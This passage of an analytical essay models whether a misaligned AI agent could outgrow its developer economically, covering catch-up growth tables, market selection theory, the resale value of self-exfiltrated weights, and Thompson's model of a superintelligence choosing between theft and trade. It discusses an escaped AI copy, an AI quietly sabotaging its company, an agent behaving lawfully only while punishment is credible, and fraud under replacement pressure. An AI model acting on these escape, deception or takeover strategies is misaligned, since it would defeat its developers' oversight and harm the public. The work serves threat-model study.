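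The table shows how long it would take to catch a rival that grows at 5% a year. Xu and Shulman suggest that an AI company might start with between 100 and a million times the resources of an escaped copy of its own system, and the columns cover that range.

| Agent's yearly growth | Years to close a 100x gap | Years to close a 10,000x gap | Years to close a 1,000,000x gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | never | never |
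| 6% | 486 | 972 | 1,458 |
| 10% | 99 | 198 | 297 |
| 20% | 34 | 69 | 103 |
| 51% (strong account at 2x) | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| 110% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The difference in growth rates matters more than the size of the gap. Making the gap 100 times larger, from 10,000 to a million, makes the wait only 50% longer, while cutting the agent's growth from 10% to 6% makes it almost five times as long.

These times apply to an agent that grows only by earning returns. Hoagy points out that the money someone controls can grow much faster when other people hand over theirs, as they did to the asset manager BlackRock. Situational Awareness grew partly this way. A misaligned agent with a good record might attract money too, though each new investor is another person who can ask for their money back.

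Faster growth across the whole economy would not necessarily help a small agent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, which might happen once AI can do most work. If a small country starts by growing at 1% a year and a country twice its size at 2%, the larger country will be three times the size of the smaller one after 25 years and six times after 40. An agent that starts far behind would fall further behind in the same way.

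Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so a leading country with less than half of world output could fall behind a bloc of all the others. Followers can also copy technology that the leader had to invent, an objection Forethought finds fairly convincing. Forethought calls its own conclusions tentative. It considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls that outcome "strikingly plausible".

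### When markets move wealth to better forecasters

Economists have long argued that accurate traders profit in markets until they hold most of the money. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis and show how it works in a simple model. In each period, either A or B happens, and traders bet on which. They all spend the same fraction of their wealth and bet the rest, dividing it between A and B in proportion to how likely they think each is. The price of a bet on A is the average of the probabilities traders assign to A, weighted by their wealth.

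Suppose the true probability of A is 60%. One trader believes this, and a much richer one believes it is 50%. Each time A happens, the accurate trader's wealth rises by a fifth relative to the other's, and each time B happens it falls by a fifth. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.020

per bet. The accurate trader would close a 10,000-fold gap in about 457 bets. If the richer trader believed 55% instead, it would take about 1,800 bets. Halving the rival's error roughly quadruples the time.

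This is the catch-up formula again, with the difference in log growth rates now coming from the difference in forecasting error. For each trader, the error is the sum over all outcomes of

true probability × ln(true probability / believed probability).

The accurate trader's growth slows as it gets richer, because its bets bring the price closer to the truth. If the market's total wealth stays the same, the trader's wealth grows by about 2% a bet while it is small, 0.5% when it holds half of all the money, and 0.02% when it holds nine tenths. The trader can eventually hold nearly all the money in the market, but its wealth can't exceed that total.

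Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a general version for complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome. Survival in these markets depends only on beliefs and patience, or how strongly people prefer to save for later, so a patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. In the example, someone who thinks an outcome has a 50% chance and saves 99% of their wealth each period eventually overtakes someone who knows the true chance is 60% but saves only 97%. A principal's regular withdrawals could cancel an agent's forecasting advantage in the same way.

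The result can fail in incomplete markets. Borrowing limits can keep people from making all the bets they would like, and *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) compares them with other restrictions on trade between people who disagree. A leverage cap might therefore slow the transfer of wealth to an accurate agent, even though it sets no maximum on that agent's wealth.

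The process may also be very slow. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calculates its speed with realistic figures and calls it "excessively slow". If investors differ even slightly in their preferences, one who is persistently wrong can come to dominate the market.

A trader can also learn the right probabilities and still lose out to one that learns them faster. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of trader. One starts with a short list of possible probabilities that includes the right one, and the other uses an all-purpose learning method. Both approach the right answer, but the second takes longer and ends up with almost none of the wealth. If the closest probability on the first trader's list is even slightly wrong, the second trader wins instead. The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on prices, but a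 very large agent would have to take that effect into account.

These models mostly follow the same traders forever. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market where new traders with random beliefs replace old ones and the true probabilities are very hard to learn from experience. Accurate traders then no longer have an advantage. An agent whose developer keeps replacing it may be in a similar position, unless each new version keeps what the last one learned.

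### Knowledge that is worth more than cash

Xu and Shulman use the hedge-fund example to argue that money is a poor measure of what the employee has. An employee who knows the fund's trading strategies could sell that knowledge to competitors. They suggest the knowledge might be worth closer to 10% of the fund's value than the 0.01% that the employee holds in cash. At 10%, the gap is tenfold, and an employee whose wealth grows 10% a year while the fund grows 5% would close it in about 49 years instead of 198.

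Xu and Shulman apply this to an imaginary AI system called Alice that cost a company $1 trillion to train. If Alice copies itself out of the company, it takes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on such a system is worth one to three times the training cost, that a second seller halves the total profit, and that this seller wins 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to a competitor, but the upper figure leaves out the halving and should be $750 billion on their assumptions.

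Even that may be too high. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until most of the profit is gone, and Xu replied that he was unsure how this would work out in practice. Selling the weights also gives the buyer a copy of everything that made Alice valuable. The weights belong to the company that trained Alice, so the sale would give that company and the courts an obvious reason to intervene. The example therefore avoids slow compounding only by dropping premise 4.

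Donald Hobson, also commenting on the post, objects to comparing resources at all, because a weaker party may be able to sabotage a stronger one or use the stronger party's resources for its own ends. Daniel Kokotajlo agrees and cites the conquistadors Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. Each defeated far larger powers, and three such cases from one small region within a generation are unlikely to be luck. Kokotajlo adds that a company could not rely on its own copy of Alice, which might refuse to help or quietly undermine the company's plans.

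If Hobson and Kokotajlo are right, a ceiling on an agent's wealth would give little protection against a very capable agent. Their objection also weakens premise 5, because such an agent would need money less. The objection applies mainly to systems far more capable than the agents that were losing money in shops and trading contests in 2026. The conquistadors had many local allies, and disease weakened the people they fought, so their conquests don't show what a small group could do alone.

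### Why a selfish agent might trade

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how an AI system far more capable than any human would behave if it cared nothing about human welfare. In the first version of the model, the system needs zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. It gains more by stealing if the theft goes unpunished. People will punish a theft only if the theft would harm them more than carrying out the punishment would. The system buys the zinc when the threat of punishment is credible.

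Thompson then assumes that the system is too strong to punish. It can take everything now, after which people produce much less, or it can take a smaller amount every year and leave them a reason to keep producing. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T the amount it can take every year without discouraging production. Taking the smaller amount is at least as good if

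δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s),

where δ is the value the system places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, δ must be at least 0.5. The same condition applies if people can flee to the territory of a rival system that takes less.

In the last version, the system has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on until the system pays in advance. If the system would gain 50 from the trade and 30 from ignoring people and doing something else, it pays as long as it values the delayed 50 at 30 or more today.

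The system therefore trades when people can punish it or make it pay first. In the other versions, it takes part of what people produce and gives nothing back. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient.

A profitable agent that works within the law is closest to the first version. An agent that cares only about its own aims would still trade honestly while punishment is likely, so years of lawful profit are weak evidence that an agent's aims are good. Its behaviour could change if it became too powerful to punish.

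Every version also assumes that what people produce will stay worth having. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that even a system that does everything better than people gains by leaving some work to them, because its time is more valuable elsewhere. This is a good argument about labour, but it is weaker for land and energy, which the system might prefer to use itself.

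### Losing influence without a rogue agent

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without any single agent setting out to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both depend on people's work. In the US, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. A government that can tax AI profits also depends less on its citizens.

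Firms would hand decisions to AI because competitors that did so would be faster and cheaper. In the milder outcome, people would still get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to meet basic needs.

This route doesn't require any one agent to have a lasting edge over all its rivals. If AI-run firms began with 5% of all business capital and grew at 10% a year while the rest grew at 5%, they would hold half of it in about 63 years. That is less than a third of the time the rogue employee needs, because the group's competitors start with only 19 times as much capital as it has. Capacity is also less of an obstacle, since the group can expand into every industry at once.

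Premise 2 matters here too. People would still own the AI-run firms, at least at first, and could pay themselves the profits or vote to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because firms and countries that hold back AI would lose ground to those that don't. They argue conceptually and don't estimate how fast this would happen. If they are right, aligning each agent with its principal would not be enough, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every firm's agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

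### Whether slow compounding suits the agent

Compounding wealth over decades makes sense only for an agent whose aims last that long, and many agents have much shorter tasks. An agent that aims only to score well on this week's trading has no use for a fortune decades from now, although it might still take foolish risks or hide its losses.

An agent with longer-lasting aims has to expect to be replaced, because developers replace their models often. Anthropic's office shop used three Claude models in 2025. Thompson argues that an AI system should be patient because it has no natural lifespan and people can back it up, but a backup is little use to the agent if nobody runs it.

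If an agent doubles its wealth relative to a rival's every year, as in the 13-year example, and has a 50% chance each year that its developer replaces it, it has about one chance in 10,000 of lasting long enough to close a 10,000-fold gap. At the strong account's growth rate, catching up takes about 25 years, and even with a 10% yearly chance of replacement, the agent has only a 7% chance of lasting that long.

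The agent's rivals would also improve. Xu and Shulman quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if someone can raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world, someone else could probably have profited six months earlier from a weaker system at half the cost. If he is right, the agent would face nearly equal competitors from the start and newer models would soon surpass it, so a growth rate that beats today's rivals may be too slow to beat those of five years from now.

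Replacement makes slow accumulation less attractive, but it can also make an agent more dangerous in the short run. In Thompson's example, the system takes the smaller amount only if δ is at least 0.5. If it has a 60% chance of replacement each year and cares only about what it gets before then, δ is at most 0.4, and it does better by taking everything now. An agent willing to break the law could also get money through theft or fraud, which may be faster than honest profit but gives many more people a reason to stop it.

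If the agent cares about what happens after it is gone and expects its successor to share its aims, it can leave the account to grow under the next model. Replacing the model would then interrupt the plan only if the new one had different aims.
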